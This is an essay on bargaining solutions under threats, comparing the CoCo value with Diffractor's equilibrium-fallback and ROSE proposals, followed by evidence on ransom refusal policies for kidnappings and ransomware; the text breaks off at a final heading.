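Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his bargaining theory to situations in which threats matter. Each party first commits to what it will do if talks fail. These two fallbacks together determine the disagreement point, and the parties then apply Nash's 1950 bargaining solution. The 1950 version of the paper describes two ways to reach the result, one from axioms and the other from a model of the negotiation.

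Each party chooses its fallback knowing how the bargaining will end. If they can pay each other, the total S is the same whatever the fallbacks are, so the first party wants d₁ − d₂ to be as large as possible and the second wants it to be as small as possible. A party therefore does better with a fallback that would cost it $1 and the other party $3 than with a fallback of doing nothing. Since the parties always reach an agreement, they never carry out their fallbacks, which affect only how they divide S.

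A fallback, like any costly threat, works only if the party is committed to it, and Nash also assumes that any agreement is enforceable. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) find that enforcement is much less of a problem in repeated games with contracts. In some of these games, a party can secure almost exactly Nash's payoff by demanding it and carrying out the recommended threat until the other side gives in.

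### The cooperative-competitive value

Kalai and Kalai give a formula for the result when two players can pay each other, which they call the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. They show that the rival solutions of Nash, Raiffa, Selten and others all agree with it in such games. Let A and B be the tables of the two players' payoffs. The first player's CoCo value is

½ max(A + B) + minmax(½(A − B)).

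The first term is half the largest total payoff the players can achieve together. The second is the minmax value of a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player's payoff in this game is half the difference between their own original payoff and the other's. The minmax value is what a player can secure on average against an opponent who plays as well as possible. Adding it shifts the shares in favour of whoever would come out further ahead in a fight.

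In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai 2011), two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If both choose the same place, they split its customers equally.

| First vendor's place | Second vendor at the airport | Second vendor at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | $120, $40 | $240, $200 |
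| Beach | $600, $80 | $300, $100 |

Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach and make $400 between them. The largest joint payoff is $680, with the first vendor at the beach and the second at the airport. In the zero-sum game both choose the beach, where half the difference between their payoffs is $100. The CoCo values are therefore $340 + $100 = $440 for the first vendor and $340 − $100 = $240 for the second. To reach them, the first vendor pays the second $160 to stay at the airport. This seems reasonable, and each vendor's fallback is what they would do if they couldn't agree.

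### What the torturer would get

Now suppose one player gains an option that costs them nothing to use and that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid. The largest joint payoff is zero, when the option isn't used. Using it would put the first player $1,000 ahead, and half of that is $500, so the CoCo value requires the other player to pay them $500. This example comes from *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, who argues that bargaining by this rule gives everyone a reason to invent nastier ways to hurt each other.

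In the running case, the largest joint payoff is again zero, when the torturer leaves the victim alone. Half the difference between their payoffs if it tortures the victim is

½(−500 + 1,000,000) = $499,750.

The rule sets the price, so the $1,000 demand doesn't appear in the calculation. When we asked whether a threat was worth making, the size of the harm mattered only because it affected the chance of payment. Under this rule, each extra dollar of harm raises the price by 50 cents, so a torturer that made the torture twice as bad would collect another $500,000.

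The torturer would also be willing to spend up to $499,750 to acquire the power to torture. The victim would want a way to retaliate, because being able to do $300,000 of damage to the torturer at no cost to themselves would lower the price by $150,000. Both parties can therefore waste large sums preparing to hurt each other, even if nobody ever gets hurt.

The CoCo value accounts for what it would cost someone to carry out a threat. If carrying it out costs k and does harm H, the power to threaten is worth (H − k)/2 when H is greater than k, and nothing otherwise. In Mechanical Blackmail, publishing the secret costs each party $1,000,000, so the blackmailer gets nothing. Kalai and Kalai contrast this with an older rule that compares what each player could secure alone, regardless of what it would cost the other player to hold them to that amount. Under the older rule, the blackmailer would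 get $500,000.

### Extortion inside the rule

If the torturer were certain that the victim would never bargain, it would save its $500. It makes torture its fallback only because it expects the victim to split the gain from avoiding torture equally. The fallback is therefore a threat by the certain-refusal test, and the bargaining rule leads to predictor extortion in this case. The victim's commitment to the rule corresponds to a policy of paying, and the torturer doesn't need to forecast the victim's behaviour because it follows from the rule.

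Diffractor finds the disagreement point suspicious because, if talks sometimes failed, the torturer would wish it had chosen a different fallback. The vendors wouldn't, because each one's best reply to the other going to the beach is to go there too.

Some people see no problem with the CoCo value here and suggest that it looks ugly only because we feel empathy for the victim, and because morality is itself a bargain already in force, which the example leaves out. Two people who care about each other, or who live under the same laws, will rarely have anything like $499,750 to gain from threats. That is a fair point about such people, but the torturer in the running case has no empathy and isn't party to any such bargain.

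### Which axiom has to go

Kalai and Kalai prove that, for games without private information, only the CoCo value satisfies all five of these axioms:

- The players' values add up to the largest joint payoff.
- Adding a fixed sum to all of a player's payoffs adds the same sum to their value.
- A player who does better than the other in every outcome gets at least as much as the other.
- Adding an option equivalent to a random mixture of existing ones changes nothing.
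- Gaining an option never lowers a player's value.

Any rule that gives the torturer less must therefore violate at least one of these axioms. Diffractor argues for dropping the last one, which Kalai and Kalai call monotonicity in actions.

The proof starts with a torturer that can't help torturing and a victim who can prevent the torture by pressing a button that transfers $499,750 to the torturer. Compared with that settlement, torture leaves each party $500,250 worse off. By that measure, neither party does better than the other in any outcome, so the other axioms imply that the torturer gets at least $499,750. Under the last axiom, giving the torturer the option not to torture can't lower its value, so it still gets at least that much.

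Diffractor objects to this final step. A victim might willingly pay a lot to someone whom chance had locked into harming them, since that person is like a natural danger, but it doesn't follow that the victim should pay as much to someone who could simply stop. In the game of Chicken, a driver whose car never had a steering wheel wins, because any sensible opponent swerves. If he had a wheel, the opponent could ask him to swerve half the time, so being able to swerve would make him worse off.

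Kalai and Kalai defend the axiom with a story about two neighbours who share a lawn. If one waters it, that neighbour gains 1 and the other gains 5. Watering it twice ruins it, and both get nothing. A fair arrangement is for one to water and the other to pay 2, so each gets 3. Suppose one neighbour's sprinkler breaks. The other would water the lawn anyway, for a gain of 1, and the neighbour with the broken sprinkler could gain 5 without paying. If the bargaining rule allowed that, each neighbour would want to break their own sprinkler before the other did, but under the CoCo value both still get 3.

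But the neighbour with the working sprinkler gets 3 only because their fallback is to leave the lawn dry, which would leave them 1 worse off and the other neighbour 5 worse off. That fallback is a threat by the certain-refusal test, like the torturer's. Kalai and Kalai accept that the result could seem unfair if one neighbour owned the lawn and the other merely liked looking at it. Giving up the axiom therefore removes a reward for threats but creates a reward for disabling oneself, which is one way to win a commitment race.

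### An equilibrium as the fallback

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions*, Diffractor proposes that the fallbacks should form an equilibrium, meaning that each party's fallback is its best choice given the other's. The parties still split the gain equally, but neither may choose a fallback merely to get a better deal. In the running case, the torturer's best choice without a bargain is to leave the victim alone. Both parties then get zero if they don't agree, so there is no gain to split and the victim pays nothing.

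Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria to Nash equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, the players can follow a shared random signal, as drivers follow a traffic light, and no player gains by ignoring it. Computers can find these equilibria much more easily than Nash equilibria, and players who can agree on a joint plan should be able to agree on a shared signal.

A game can have many equilibria, and the proposal doesn't determine which one should be the fallback. In the $1,000 example, using the option costs its owner nothing, so using it and not using it are both best choices. The payment is $500 if the fallback is that the owner uses the option, and zero if the fallback is that the owner doesn't. With more than two players, one also has to decide whether the people outside a group act together, split into smaller groups or fight among themselves.

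The payment can also jump because of a tiny change in what someone wants. A torturer that would lose $1 by torturing gets nothing. One that would gain $1 has torture as its best choice, and gets about $500,000. A reader of Diffractor's essay pointed out that such a rule gives agents a reason to change their preferences before they bargain. Under this rule, the $2,000 drug that makes torture worth $300 to the torturer would bring it

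½(300 + 1,000,000) = $500,150.

### The ROSE value when one party can only pay

Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value, avoids this jump. "ROSE" stands for "random-order surplus extraction". The simplest case has one party that can act and another that can only pay. Let U₁ be the payoff of the party that acts and U₂ that of the party that pays, before any payment. The ROSE values are:

- max U₁ for the party that acts
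- max(U₁ + U₂) − max U₁ for the party that pays.

The party that acts gets what it could have got by doing what it preferred without an agreement, plus a cent or so to make agreeing worthwhile. The payer keeps the rest. In the running case, the torturer can get at most zero without an agreement, so the victim pays nothing. The torturer that took the drug could get $300, so the victim pays $300, and the drug isn't worth buying.

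Five conditions are enough to single out this rule in the simple case. Each party gets at least what it can secure alone, the parties waste no joint gain, and duplicate options change nothing. The party that acts never loses by gaining options. The fifth condition, which Diffractor calls threat resistance, is that the result isn't affected by buttons that destroy the parties' payoffs without reducing the payoff of whoever presses them.

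In the running case, the proof starts with a torturer that can only leave the victim alone, so both parties get zero. We then give the torturer buttons that destroy any amount of either party's payoff. By the last condition, both values are still zero. Adding torture as an option doesn't change them either, because the torturer could already use the buttons to destroy $1,000,000 of the victim's payoff and $500 of its own. Finally, we take the buttons away. Losing options can't help the torturer, and it can still secure zero by leaving the victim alone, so its value remains zero. Since the parties waste nothing, the victim's value is zero too.

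Another example is an act that is worth $10 to the person doing it and costs the other party $100. The largest joint payoff is zero, when nobody does it. Under the CoCo value, the doer gets half of $110, which is $55, for not doing it. Under the ROSE value, they get $10. They would do it even if they were certain that nobody would pay, so they aren't making a threat. The $10 compensates them for what they give up, and the extra $45 under the CoCo value rewards them for the damage they could do.

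The table shows what each rule would pay the party that can do harm, leaving out the odd cent.

| What that party can do | CoCo value | Equilibrium fallback | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose $500 to cost the victim $1,000,000 | $499,750 | $0 | $0 |
| Gain $300 and cost the victim $1,000,000 | $500,150 | $500,150 | $300 |
| Cost the other party $1,000 for nothing | $500 | $0 to $500 | $0 |
| Gain $10 and cost the other party $100 | $55 | $55 | $10 |
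| Lose $1,000,000 to cost the victim the same | $0 | $0 | $0 |

### When both parties can act

If both parties can act, each wants to move first and have the other adapt. Diffractor handles this with an "initiative game", in which a coin toss decides who moves first.

The party that moves first expects the other to respond with whatever is best for itself. It can pay the other just enough to choose the response with the largest joint payoff instead, and keep the rest. Let E₁ be the most that the first player can get this way by choosing the right opening move x:

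E₁ = max over x of [max over y of (U₁ + U₂) − max over y of U₂],

where y is the second player's response. The second player then makes a counter-offer. It promises the first player E₁, plus a cent, for playing its part in the best joint outcome of the whole game, and keeps whatever is left. If M is the largest joint payoff, the second player gets M − E₁. With the roles reversed, the second player gets E₂ and the first gets M − E₂. Averaging over the coin toss, the first player's ROSE value is

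½M + ½(E₁ − E₂).

This has the same form as the CoCo value, but it compares what each player could extract by moving first instead of how far ahead each could get in a fight.

The hot-dog vendors show the difference. If the first vendor moves first, she goes to the beach. Her rival would make $100 by joining her and $80 at the airport, so she pays him $20 to stay away and keeps $580. If he moves first, he goes to the beach. She would make $300 by joining him and $240 at the airport, so he could pay her $60 to stay away and keep $140 of his $200. She then offers to pay him $60 to go to the airport while she takes the beach. With the $80 he makes there, he still gets $140, and she keeps $540. On average she gets $560 and he gets $120.

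Under the ROSE value, the first vendor pays her rival $40 when he earns $80 at the airport, compared with $160 under the CoCo value. If he went to the beach instead, she would lose $300 and he would gain only $20, and the ROSE value gives her loss much less weight than the CoCo value does.

Suppose the first player gains a button that destroys $1,000,000 of the second player's payoff whatever the second player does. Pressing it lowers both the joint payoff and what the second player could get by maximizing its own payoff by $1,000,000, so E₁, the difference between them, doesn't change. When the second player moves first, the first has no reason to press the button, so E₂ doesn't change either. Diffractor proves that this holds for any number of players and for buttons of any strength. The rule also has no sudden jumps, and each player gets at least what they could secure alone.

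The usual way to extend the rule to more players is to add them to a team in random order and give each the value they add, treating everyone not on the team as the opposing team. Diffractor tested this with a shared house containing a bomb that will go off unless someone gives it a dollar. The bomb counts as a player, and it loses $1 if it doesn't go off and nobody pays it. Whichever team has the bomb bears that loss, so almost every team is worse off with it, and the usual method gives the bomb less than it could get by exploding. The ROSE value instead lines up all the players in random order and lets those at the front extract what they can from those behind.

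### The torturer's machine

The ROSE value doesn't reward a player for having a button that does harm unconditionally, but the torturer threatens to torture the victim *unless* they pay. Suppose payment is a move in the running case and the torturer can switch on a machine that tortures anyone who doesn't hand over $1,000. If the torturer moves first, it switches on the machine, and the victim's best response is to pay the $1,000. If the victim moves first, the torturer gets nothing. The torturer's ROSE value is therefore $500, compared with zero when torture was a simple act.

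A machine that demanded $900,000 would be worth $450,000. The price no longer depends directly on the harm, so making the torture twice as bad adds nothing if the demand stays the same. But the harm still limits how much the torturer can demand, and a terrible enough harm would let the torturer demand everything the victim owns.

Diffractor recognised this weakness from the start, and so chose the term "threat resistance" over "threat immunity". Conditional threats still work, but in proportion to what the threatener gets out of them. If both sides became expert at making them, each would have a roughly even chance of getting its own way completely. A rule can't easily exclude conditional threats, because a promise to reward cooperation has the same structure.

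In later comments, Diffractor described a possible replacement. Its first version turned out to have the same weakness, and it is unclear how to extend that version to more than two players. Diffractor then reported a second version that provably avoids the weakness, but added that a lot of work remained.

### The baker's profit

A reader objected that the ROSE value would make an honest baker lose money. Once the bread is baked, the baker can only give it to a customer or throw it away, and neither is worth anything to him, so a customer who would pay $8 for a loaf gets it for a cent. The reader suggested settling the price before baking. If the ingredients cost $1, the customer would then agree to pay $1.01. If there is only an even chance that the customer will want the bread, and they pay only when they do, the price would be $2.02. The baker would still earn only about a cent per loaf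 on average.

This happens because the simple ROSE rule gives the whole joint gain to the party that pays. The baker's refusal to hand over a loaf he would otherwise throw away looks just like the torturer's refusal to leave the victim alone, since neither would gain anything by following through.

The baker does better if he can commit to a price. If he moves first, he can announce that he will sell only for $8, and the customer just barely accepts. If the customer moves first, the baker gets nothing. With commitment allowed, the baker's ROSE value is $4, the same as his CoCo value. But a fixed price is the same kind of move as the torturer's machine, so the rule can't let the baker profit from such commitments without letting the torturer profit too.

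One could distinguish the baker from the torturer on the grounds that the baker withholds a benefit while the torturer does harm. But this requires a baseline for what the other party is entitled to, which is the moral question the certain-refusal test was meant to avoid. It also wouldn't distinguish the baker from the neighbour who refuses to water a shared lawn.

### Without money, the answer may not be unique

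So far we have assumed that the parties can pay each other. When they can't, Diffractor applies the same idea by giving them an imaginary currency, with exchange rates that depend on which agreement is being considered. An agreement is a ROSE point if the two sides' claims balance at that agreement's exchange rates.

At a ROSE point, each party does at least as well as they would on average if a coin toss decided which of them could choose any outcome that the other wouldn't walk away from. The disagreement point only limits what each party can ask for. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing a cake worth $100 to each of them, and have nothing else to trade. Both Nash's solution and the ROSE point give each half. If failing to agree would also cost Bob $1,000, Nash's solution gives Alice the whole cake. The ROSE point doesn't change, because she could never have asked for more than the whole cake.

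Some bargaining problems have several ROSE points, while Nash's solution is always unique. Diffractor suggests further rounds of bargaining to choose among them. Each round would improve what the parties get if the next one fails, so they would soon be arguing over very little. Diffractor hasn't proved that this works. One reader worried that a single obstinate player could threaten to ruin the whole agreement over the small amount still in dispute.

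### How economists have treated threats since Nash

Other researchers have mostly extended Nash's approach to threats instead of trying to limit how much threats are rewarded. *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* lets every group of players choose a joint threat, then applies a settlement rule closely related to the usual method of adding people to a team in random order. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) divides bargaining solutions into cooperative and competitive parts, much as Kalai and Kalai do for games. It finds that Nash's 1950 solution is the only one that satisfies a corresponding axiom and doesn't depend on the units used to measure each party's satisfaction.

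Ray and Vohra (2024) come closer to the idea that a threat should only set a limit. In their model, groups of players can threaten to make their own arrangements. Any agreement must give a group at least what it could get that way, but this amount isn't subtracted from the payoffs as a disagreement point is. If two members of a larger partnership could make $10 by themselves and already get $50 from the partnership, their threat to leave changes nothing. This treats a threat to leave much as the ROSE point treats the disagreement point in the cake example. But it doesn't cover threats to stay and torture the others.

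### Can a harsh fallback be a sound policy?

The case against the CoCo value assumes that the torturer's fallback isn't serious, because the torturer would rather save $500 once talks have failed. A reader of *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions* replied that this treats the fallback as an act to be judged after talks fail. Someone who follows FDT or updateless reasoning would judge it as a policy. In Chicken, a driver can choose a policy of going straight when talks fail, and that may be the best policy.

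The numbers support the reply. Suppose the torturer will torture anyone who refuses to bargain, and everyone else pays the CoCo value. It makes $499,750 from each person who settles and loses $500 on each who refuses, so the policy is profitable if more than about one person in 1,000 settles. A defender of refusal can't dismiss this fallback just because torturing someone would be a mistake at the time, since refusing to pay after a false alarm would be too.

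They can reply that the policy is profitable only because people bargain by the CoCo value, and that it would lose money if everyone refused to. Kalai and Kalai find a similar pair of equilibria in their model of voluntary arbitration. In one, both players accept the arbitrator and receive their CoCo values. In the other, they reject arbitration and play an ordinary equilibrium of the game, which in the running case means no torture and no payment. Kalai and Kalai suggest that people's sense of fairness may decide which occurs.

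The same reader also suggested basing the disagreement point on what actually happens when talks fail. That would make the parties more willing to use the rule, but if they always agree, nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise. The reader proposed learning this from cases where bargaining breaks down. A torturer that expected victims to judge it by its record would then have a reason to torture a few refusers, at $500 each, to raise the price for everyone else.

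The ROSE value replaces the race to commit with a coin toss. Two parties who don't know which of them will have the advantage might accept that, but a torturer that has already switched on its machine would do worse under it. Diffractor admits having no argument that such a rule follows from more basic assumptions about how agents behave.

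## Does refusing to pay reduce threats in practice?

Refusing to pay ransoms probably prevents some kidnappings, but far fewer than the thought experiment suggests. Hostages whose governments refuse are also more likely to die. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand money, have become more common even as a smaller share of victims pay. Kidnappers and ransomware gangs usually want money, but they often can't tell who will refuse, or they attack refusers anyway.

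### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

The United States and the United Kingdom have policies of making no concessions to terrorist kidnappers, while several European governments reportedly pay ransoms. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) compared three groups of countries using a model that detects dates when the rate of kidnapping changed. It estimates that concessions led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more over the longer period from 1978 to 2013. *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016) reports that Sandler described making concessions as trading one hostage for another, because each release that a government buys leads to about one more abduction.

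In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Jenkins (2018) reports how often the kidnappers in this study won concessions.

| Hostages' nationality | Concessions, 1978–2000 | Concessions, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union, except British | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

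None of these groups always pays or always refuses. Kidnappers of Americans got something in about one case in ten, sometimes because another government gave in. Kidnappers of people from the "paying" countries got nothing in three cases out of four. The study therefore compares groups with somewhat different chances of payment.

Its estimates also depend on what else changed at the time. The median rate of kidnapping rose by 80% for the European Union after 2006 and by 72% for the ten paying countries after 2008, although concessions had become only slightly more common. Jenkins mentions anecdotal evidence that al Qaeda was taking hostages in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. Some of the increase may therefore reflect where kidnappers operated rather than what governments paid.

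In *Negotiating with terrorists* (2011), Arin, Feess and Reich studied 1,448 kidnappings, hijackings and sieges in 125 countries between 1978 and 2005. They measured the severity of hostage-taking in each country and year with an index that combines the numbers of attacks, deaths and hostages. When the share of cases in which anyone negotiated rose by 1%, the index rose by about 0.72%. When the share in which the terrorists won something rose by 1%, the index rose by only 0.37%. They concluded that failed negotiations are even worse than successful ones, which would be odd if terrorists choose targets by expected payment.

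But these percentages don't support that conclusion. One more percentage point of negotiation has almost the same estimated effect as one more percentage point of success (0.98 and 1.04 in the study's units). The second percentage is lower because successes were half as common as negotiations, so a 1% rise in their share is a smaller change. The study's better argument is that success has no significant effect once the model also includes negotiation. The main estimate uses only 240 observations. In the monthly data for individual countries, hostage-taking rose after more negotiation in Iraq and Lebanon but fell in Colombia.

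Individual cases also suggest that concessions lead to more demands. Jenkins describes how Brazil released 15 prisoners in 1969 to free the American ambassador. Guerrillas then kidnapped other diplomats, and Brazil released 40 prisoners for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss. The Argentine government's refusal to give in may have protected officials, but it led guerrillas to kidnap people whose employers would pay, and companies' ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Uruguay also refused, but kidnappings continued there, often for publicity. Jenkins concludes that the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is better than the evidence that refusing them deters it.

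### What happens to the hostages of governments that refuse?

In March 2013, militants in Syria kidnapped two aid workers who were travelling together, David Haines and Federico Motka, and held them in the same prison. Motka, an Italian, went free in May 2014. The Islamic State beheaded Haines, who was British, four months later. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Held Hostage*, which opens with this case, found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Western hostages, according to Jenkins.

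New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) used public sources to trace 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates took hostage between 2001 and 2016. Of the hostages held by jihadists, 81% of those from the European Union (excluding Britain) went free, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. The Islamic State released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria, but all four Americans it held there died.

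New America found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. The largest group was Americans, with 225 hostages, followed by 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 Britons. These totals can't show whether refusal deters kidnappers, because they don't account for how many people from each country were living or working in dangerous places. Even more Americans might have been taken if their government had paid. Brandt and colleagues try to estimate that effect of paying, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

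We can combine their figures to compare how many people each policy leaves dead or captive. Suppose jihadists abduct 100 Americans under a policy of refusing to pay, and 25 go free while 75 die or remain captive. If paying led to 87% more abductions, the highest estimate, jihadists would take 187 people. At the European rate of release, 36 of them would die or remain captive. Refusing would then prevent 87 abductions but leave 39 more people dead or captive.

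This result depends on how much paying would help Americans. Jihadists are especially hostile to the United States, and may kill American hostages for revenge or publicity whatever Washington offers. With 187 abductions, the United States would lose fewer people by paying than by refusing only if paying raised the share of Americans who go free from 25% to more than 60%. French hostages fared much better than Americans even though jihadists are hostile to France too. This suggests that ransoms matter, but doesn't show that they would help Americans that much. The calculation also leaves out anyone killed in attacks that the ransoms pay for.

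In the earlier notation, an 87% increase means f/t is about 0.53, so kidnappers take refusers more than half as often as payers. With the torturer's stakes, refusing is the better policy only if that ratio is below 0.001.

### Why do kidnappers take people whose governments refuse?

Jenkins argues that a policy of refusal may not deter kidnappers because they may not know about it, believe it or care. Of 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016, 18 were held by remote tribal groups or lone individuals, who are unlikely to have understood American policy. Other kidnappers had reason to doubt it. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran, hoping to free hostages in Lebanon, and the hostage-takers released some people while kidnapping others.

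Unknown kidnappers, mostly criminal gangs, accounted for another 118 of the 356 cases. A gang that expects money from a family or an employer has no reason to care whether the government would pay. Militants may also want something they would get even if nobody paid, such as publicity or protection from air strikes. In *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions?*, Liu and Eisner (2024) studied 140 insurgent groups between 1998 and 2012 and linked changes in kidnapping to the groups' efforts to extract resources and provide public services. Those efforts may rely on kidnapping to keep people under control. An abduction for these purposes isn't a threat under the certain-refusal test, because the group would carry it out even if it were sure nobody would pay.

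Kidnappers may not know a victim's nationality. The West Point researchers found that jihadists often seized people opportunistically, and that nationality seemed to affect what happened to hostages more than who was taken. If so, a government's refusal to pay matters mainly after the abduction, when it can do little to protect that hostage.

Jenkins thinks the fate of kidnappers matters more than policies on ransom. Families in the United States routinely paid, but ordinary criminals seldom kidnapped anyone because they were likely to end up in prison. A small change to the break-even condition shows why. Let m be what making the threat costs the extortionist whether or not the victim pays, including the risk of prison. The threat is then worth making only if

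q > (k + m)/(c + k).

In the running case, an m of $400 raises the chance of payment the torturer needs from one-third to 60%. If m is above $1,000, the torturer loses money even if every victim pays. Better policing can therefore protect even people who would pay.

### Punishing people who pay

Governments can also try to make victims refuse. The forum post *Thomas C. Schelling's “Strategy of Conflict”* quotes Schelling's observation that a "sufficiently severe and certain penalty" for paying blackmail can protect a potential victim. The penalty gives victims a commitment they may be unable to make themselves. Because the law is public, an extortionist can learn about it without predicting anyone's character, and then has less reason to expect payment.

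Let F be the penalty and s the chance that the authorities discover the payment. Paying costs the victim c + sF on average, so refusing is cheaper if

sF > H − c.

In the running case, the expected penalty, sF, would have to be above $999,000, the same threshold as for a penalty that victims impose on themselves. If the authorities discover only one payment in ten, the penalty would have to cost the victim the equivalent of almost $10 million. No ordinary fine would stop someone from paying to avoid torture or save their child. A business that would lose $2 million by refusing a $500,000 demand is easier to deter, since a penalty of just over $1.5 million is enough if discovery is certain.

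A large enough penalty for paying makes refusing the better act even after the threat arrives, which a disposition to refuse does not do by itself. A CDT agent would therefore refuse, and the extortionist can foresee this. But if the extortionist makes the threat anyway, the victim must choose between suffering the harm and paying the ransom and facing the penalty as well. If the victim pays in secret, the extortionist can then threaten to report the payment.

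Italy tried to make ransoms harder to pay with a law of March 1991 that required the authorities to freeze the assets of kidnapping victims and their close families. Individual magistrates had previously done this at their own discretion. *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete 2021) reports 511 ransom kidnappings in Italy between 1974 and 1984, an average of 46 a year, and about ten a year between 1985 and 1994. Most of the decline came before the law, and Barbieri and Mete call the law a weak explanation for it. They put more weight on political pressure and on changes in policing, including an operation in which armed forces killed all four members of a gang before they could carry out a planned abduction. The drug trade had also become a more attractive business for the Calabrian mafia, the ’Ndrangheta.

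The law also did not reliably stop payments. Barbieri and Mete think ransoms very likely continued, some through intermediaries and secret state funds. Families whose accounts the authorities froze felt betrayed and looked for other ways to pay.

Paying did not guarantee release either. Cesare Casella's family paid one billion lire in 1988, and his kidnappers told them to treat it as a first instalment. They held him for 743 days in all. His case supports two of the arguments for refusing, since his kidnappers broke their side of the bargain and used the first payment to demand more. But release was by far the most common outcome in the 654 Italian kidnappings whose outcomes Barbieri and Mete examined. The kidnappers released the victim in 440 of them, and the victim died in 79.

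Freezing a family's bank account might also change how long kidnappers hold someone. In *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*, Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2012) studied 134 people who survived kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010. After the law, captivity tended to be either very short or very long. The researchers suggest that some kidnappers hurried to get money before the authorities could act, while in other cases families needed longer to borrow from friends.

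That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 13% of the cases, about 17, came after the law. The law had no significant effect on the length of captivity until the researchers allowed for a general trend towards longer kidnappings, after which it seemed to shorten them. Its estimated effect on the chance of a very short kidnapping was 6.54 × 10⁻⁴⁸, which is effectively zero. The study also left out the 28 victims who died and any unreported kidnappings. If freezing assets discouraged families from going to the police, as one former negotiator reported, some of the apparent fall in kidnapping could have been a fall in reporting.

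Punishing kidnappers more harshly can harm hostages too. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, found that more Italian hostages died after the state raised sentences for kidnapping, because killing a hostage then added less to a kidnapper's punishment. Deaths fell when the state also raised sentences for murder.

### More refusals and more ransomware

Ransomware should be a better test of whether refusal reduces threats, because the attackers mostly want money. The share of victims who pay has fallen, but estimates vary.

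| Source and period | Whom it covers | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Coveware, third quarter of 2025 | Ransomware victims in its data | 23% |
| Coveware, second quarter of 2026 | Victims whose data the attackers only stole | 15% |
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Estimated from cryptocurrency payments | 28.8% |
| Sophos, 2026 | Victims whose data the attackers encrypted | 48% |

Paganini's *Ransomware payments hit record low* (2025) reports that the payment rate fell to 23%, continuing a six-year decline, according to Coveware, which helps companies respond to extortion. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes another record low. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives an estimate from Chainalysis, which tracks cryptocurrency, and says the rate was 78.9% in 2022. But Sophos (2026), a security company, finds that the share of victims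 who pay after their data is encrypted has stayed near its four-year average of about half.

The companies' figures differ partly because they count different victims. According to Sophos, attackers encrypted data in 56% of attacks. If 48% of those victims paid and nobody else did, about 27% of all attacks led to payment, close to the figures from Coveware and Chainalysis. Victims who have backups or face only the release of stolen data lose less by refusing than victims who can't work without their files. A lower overall payment rate may therefore mean that attacks have become less harmful, rather than that victims have adopted a policy of refusing.

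Meanwhile, criminals claimed to have carried out 50% more attacks in 2025 than in 2024. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* says the number of payments stayed roughly flat. The payment rate would then have fallen from about 63% in 2024 to 42%, not to the published 28.8%, so the figures are not quite consistent. Criminals also have a reason to exaggerate their number of victims. Still, these figures show no sign that falling payment rates have reduced attacks.

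Attackers motivated by money can have reason to continue even when most victims refuse. Publishing stolen files or withholding a key costs the attacker almost nothing, so k is close to zero and an attack is profitable whenever qc is greater than m. In Coveware's figures for the third quarter of 2025, 23% of victims paid and the average payment was $376,941, so an attack brought in about $87,000 on average. Attackers whose costs were lower than that could still profit. Larger payments can also make up for refusals. In the Chainalysis data, the median payment rose by 368% in 2025, to nearly $60,000, and total revenue changed little.

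### Can attackers recognise refusers?

Some attackers don't need to know in advance who will pay. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes two kinds of ransomware campaign. Groups such as Akira carry out many cheap attacks on medium-sized companies. In July and August 2025, Akira used a single software vulnerability to attack record numbers of victims. It could attack a company with that vulnerability even if the company firmly intended not to pay. Other groups spend more on each attack and choose large companies. They demand more, but fewer of their victims pay.

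Attackers who choose a large company are predicting that it can pay, which doesn't mean they expect it to. Paganini reports that large firms are refusing to pay because paying rarely prevents leaks, yet attackers still target them. Kidnappers in Italy also assessed ability to pay. Detotto and colleagues cite a negotiator's account of kidnappers investigating a family's wealth and how quickly the family could turn it into cash. In Sardinia, kidnappers held managers and entrepreneurs longer than self-employed professionals, probably because a family needs time to raise money from a business or a building.

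If an extortionist selects victims by wealth, a rich person who would refuse to pay is no less likely to be threatened than one who would pay. This extortionist is like MacAskill's predictor, who bases predictions on nationality.

A ban on ransom payments could give attackers better information, since they can look up which organisations it covers. In July 2025, the UK government said it planned to ban public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure from paying ransoms. Local and state governments had the highest payment rate of any sector in the Sophos data, at 72%, so such bans could prevent many payments. But mass campaigns might still hit public bodies by chance, and selective groups could switch to private companies, much as guerrillas in Argentina turned from officials to executives. Judging a ban would therefore require comparing attacks on public bodies before and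 after it, counting attacks on organisations it doesn't cover, and measuring the damage to those that could no longer pay.

### Refusing to protect other people

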